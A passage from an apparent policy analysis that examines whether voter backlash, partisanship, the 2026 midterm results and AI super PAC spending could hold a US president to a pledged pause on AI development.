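Polls suggest many voters would dislike a resumption, although fewer would if strict safety standards replaced the pause. The dislike would probably be bipartisan. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it.

The president's own supporters might still excuse an empty threat. Trager and Vavreck tested this by surveying 10,400 Americans after the 2006 midterm elections. Each person read one invasion story much like Tomz's, but the researchers also randomly varied the president's party and whether the other party in Congress supported or sharply criticised the president's decision. The penalty for the empty threat did not depend on the president's party.

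A second experiment, in 2008, added wars in which more than 4,000 American soldiers died. Democratic presidents were more popular than Republican ones after a lost war, and Republicans were more popular after a peaceful outcome, particularly among independents. Some of these differences were larger than the difference between winning and losing the war. Trager and Vavreck explain them with the same logic as the saying that only Nixon could go to China. When a Democrat goes to war, people assume that it must have been necessary.

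On this evidence, the president's party should have little effect on how much voters punish the inconsistency of resuming AI development, but a large effect on how much they punish the policy itself. Party can have that second effect only if voters have a fairly settled idea of where each party stands on the issue. Voters had such an idea about war in 2008, but may not have one about AI.

*Is There a Trump Effect?* likewise found that voters of both parties penalised an abandoned threat equally, but the experiment took place between Trump's election in 2016 and his inauguration, before he had a record in office. Voters have since had ten years to form opinions of him. An equal loss of approval in both parties also need not mean an equal loss of votes. A president whose approval among his own party fell from 85% to 75% (invented figures) would still have most of the party behind him, and Trager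 and Vavreck note that party loyalty is the best single predictor of how Americans vote in national elections.

Criticism from the president's own side could weaken that loyalty. Groeling and Baum found that such criticism reduces approval more than criticism from the opposition does. Criticism from a Republican such as Senator Josh Hawley, who has opened an inquiry into OpenAI, might therefore hurt a Republican president who resumed AI development more than criticism from any Democrat could.

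In the September AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. People who trust neither party have no partisan reason to excuse a broken pledge, so they should find it easier to blame the leader who broke it. But they also have no obvious party to vote for instead.

Other polls from the same month differ on which party has the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that the New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on the issue, and that this was the only good news for them in the survey. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found independents siding with the Democrats on AI, although the vast majority of those independents disapproved of the Democrats' work in Congress. Opinion is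 unlikely to have moved that far in two weeks. More likely, many people have no firm view about which party is better on AI, and their answers depend on how the pollster asks.

A president whose approval rating on AI was as low as Trump's 31% would have few approving voters to lose by resuming development, and many of those would probably welcome faster development. However, a president who had pledged a pause would presumably have gained some support from the pledge and could lose it by resuming.

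Feelings about a president can also affect votes for the party's other candidates. About six in ten voters in November's midterm elections said Trump was a factor in their decision, according to the exit poll published by CBS News (2026).

### How much AI weighs with voters

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues they said they cared about. Half of them said that AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI regulation. He would surely have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result easier to believe.

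In the CBS News exit poll, voters similarly named the economy most often as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. Such polls may understate concern about AI, because someone who fears losing a job to it or blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill can reasonably answer "the economy".

Even if voters rank AI last among issues in a year without a pause, they might rank it higher during one, because a pause would be in the news constantly and would affect share prices and jobs. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue than it was in June. But people are better at reporting their own priorities than at predicting everyone's, so that figure is better evidence of the attention AI was getting than of what will matter in future elections.

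Promises to other countries may have even less effect on elections. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans studied how long leaders stay in office and found that democratic leaders who won a concession in a crisis lasted no longer than those who fought or stayed out. Those who won wars lasted no longer than those who lost them. Trager and Vavreck list several possible reasons, including that international crises have little effect on democratic elections. An AI pause would affect domestic life much more than most crises do, so it may influence elections more than they do.

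Leaders can also choose when to act. In 1971 the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, urged Richard Nixon to delay the American withdrawal from Vietnam so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 election. A president could likewise wait until just after an election to resume AI development.

### The elections of 3 November 2026

The 2026 midterms were the first national elections in which AI was a prominent subject. The Democrats regained control of Congress, but their victory had strong causes unrelated to AI. The president's party typically loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026) noted. CBS News (2026) found that the economic issues that helped elect Trump in 2024 hurt his party in 2026.

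The most striking result for AI came in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, the Republican senator Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Two committees linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million on Graham's behalf and she lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on a campaign as long as it does not coordinate with the candidate.)

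Data centres also featured in campaigns elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents, as did Democrats in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. But it also reports that Democrats won almost every statewide race in Texas. When a party does that well, its candidates who talked about data centres would have done well anyway, so it is hard to say how many votes the subject added.

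Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future's donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, while Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

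| Network | What it wants | Spending | Backed candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, many in safe seats |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |

An independent tracker run by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million in spending by AI super PACs. It covered House and Senate races, so it left out, for example, the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor.

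The win rates mostly reflect how each network chose its candidates. Leading the Future supported many who were certain to win. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. This is weak evidence about AI, however, because White counts crypto and AI money together, and crypto's main super PAC alone spent $166 million.

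In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either the AI safety network or the AI industry network lost, according to a Fortune finding cited by Stan. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, the Republicans backed by the safety network should have done better than those backed by the industry. Both groups mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered more than the candidates' positions on AI.

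The most expensive fight over AI policy was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who cared about AI safety could choose either man, so the result is weak evidence of how much they cared.

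Politicians and their donors nevertheless behaved as if ties to the AI industry could lose a candidate votes. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Miller and colleagues report that both networks largely withdrew direct support for candidates in most general elections. Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, came out for state AI regulation that Leading the Future's donors opposed, even though the network had spent money on him.

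### When people could vote on data centres directly

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that Stan counted. NDTV Profit instead reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, but the result was lopsided either way. This is good evidence that hostility to the AI industry can decide a vote when people can express it without voting against their party or giving up anything else they care about, as they can on a ballot measure.

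In congressional races, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities nationally and in every contested Senate state opposed having one in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but Republicans, most of whom were also opposed, still voted overwhelmingly Republican.

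Those Republicans may have cared more about other issues than data centres. Or they may not have blamed their candidate, who might also have opposed the data centre or had no say over it. A president who lifted an AI pause would find it much harder to avoid blame, so the behaviour of these Republicans probably understates the risk to such a president.

Data centres are also an imperfect stand-in for a pause, because someone can vote against a noisy building that uses a lot of water and electricity without having any opinion about superintelligence. The NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit is more relevant. Two-thirds of voters in it said that AI would do society more harm than good, but the poll did not show that this opinion affected anyone's vote.

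Campaigners drew bolder conclusions. The advocacy group Climate Power said an exit poll it commissioned from Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). But the group has an interest in that result, and an advantage on an issue need not decide anyone's vote. Bores called an alliance with the worst of the AI industry "just kryptonite for a campaign". Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First, called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, although Leading the Future pointed out that any such law still needs 60 votes in the Senate. All these people have a reason to convince politicians that AI decides elections.

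The independent evidence indicates that many voters are hostile to the AI industry and that candidates have noticed. This hostility decides votes on data centres, but nobody has shown that it outweighs party or the economy when people choose their representatives.

### Who would make the charge

If Trump or another Republican president resumed development, Democrats would have a motive and the means to attack the decision. In the Quinnipiac survey, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. With a majority in the House, Democrats can also hold hearings and demand documents, which would help journalists establish what the president had promised and when development restarted. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House, has said that protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the new majority.

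If a Democratic president resumed, Republicans would be more likely to say that the pause should never have happened and that it had set the country back a year in the race with China. That could lose the president votes, but it would not make the pledge any more binding. The criticism would grow the longer the pause lasted, and resuming would be the natural way to answer it.

Someone in the president's own party would then have to accuse the president of breaking a promise, probably in a primary. Money can matter in primaries because many voters do not know the candidates. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for that reason and spent $27.38 million on them, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (2026). Few challengers defeat a sitting president for the nomination, but the threat of a challenge could still matter to a president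 worried about re-election.

An opposition could also argue that the president should have set strict safety standards instead of stopping development. This might be the easiest position to defend in a general election, since most voters prefer standards to a ban. But this argument would not help enforce the pledge either, because the opposition could make it whether the president kept the pause or ended it.

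Advocacy groups might accuse the president of breaking the pledge if the parties did not. Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, says it will oppose candidates whom the AI industry backs. Public First wants stronger safeguards, which is not the same as a pause, and Anthropic, one of its major backers, could train larger models again once a pause ended. But Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a slowdown, so the company might object to a resumption. A president could not be sure whether any group with a large advertising budget would remind voters of the pledge.
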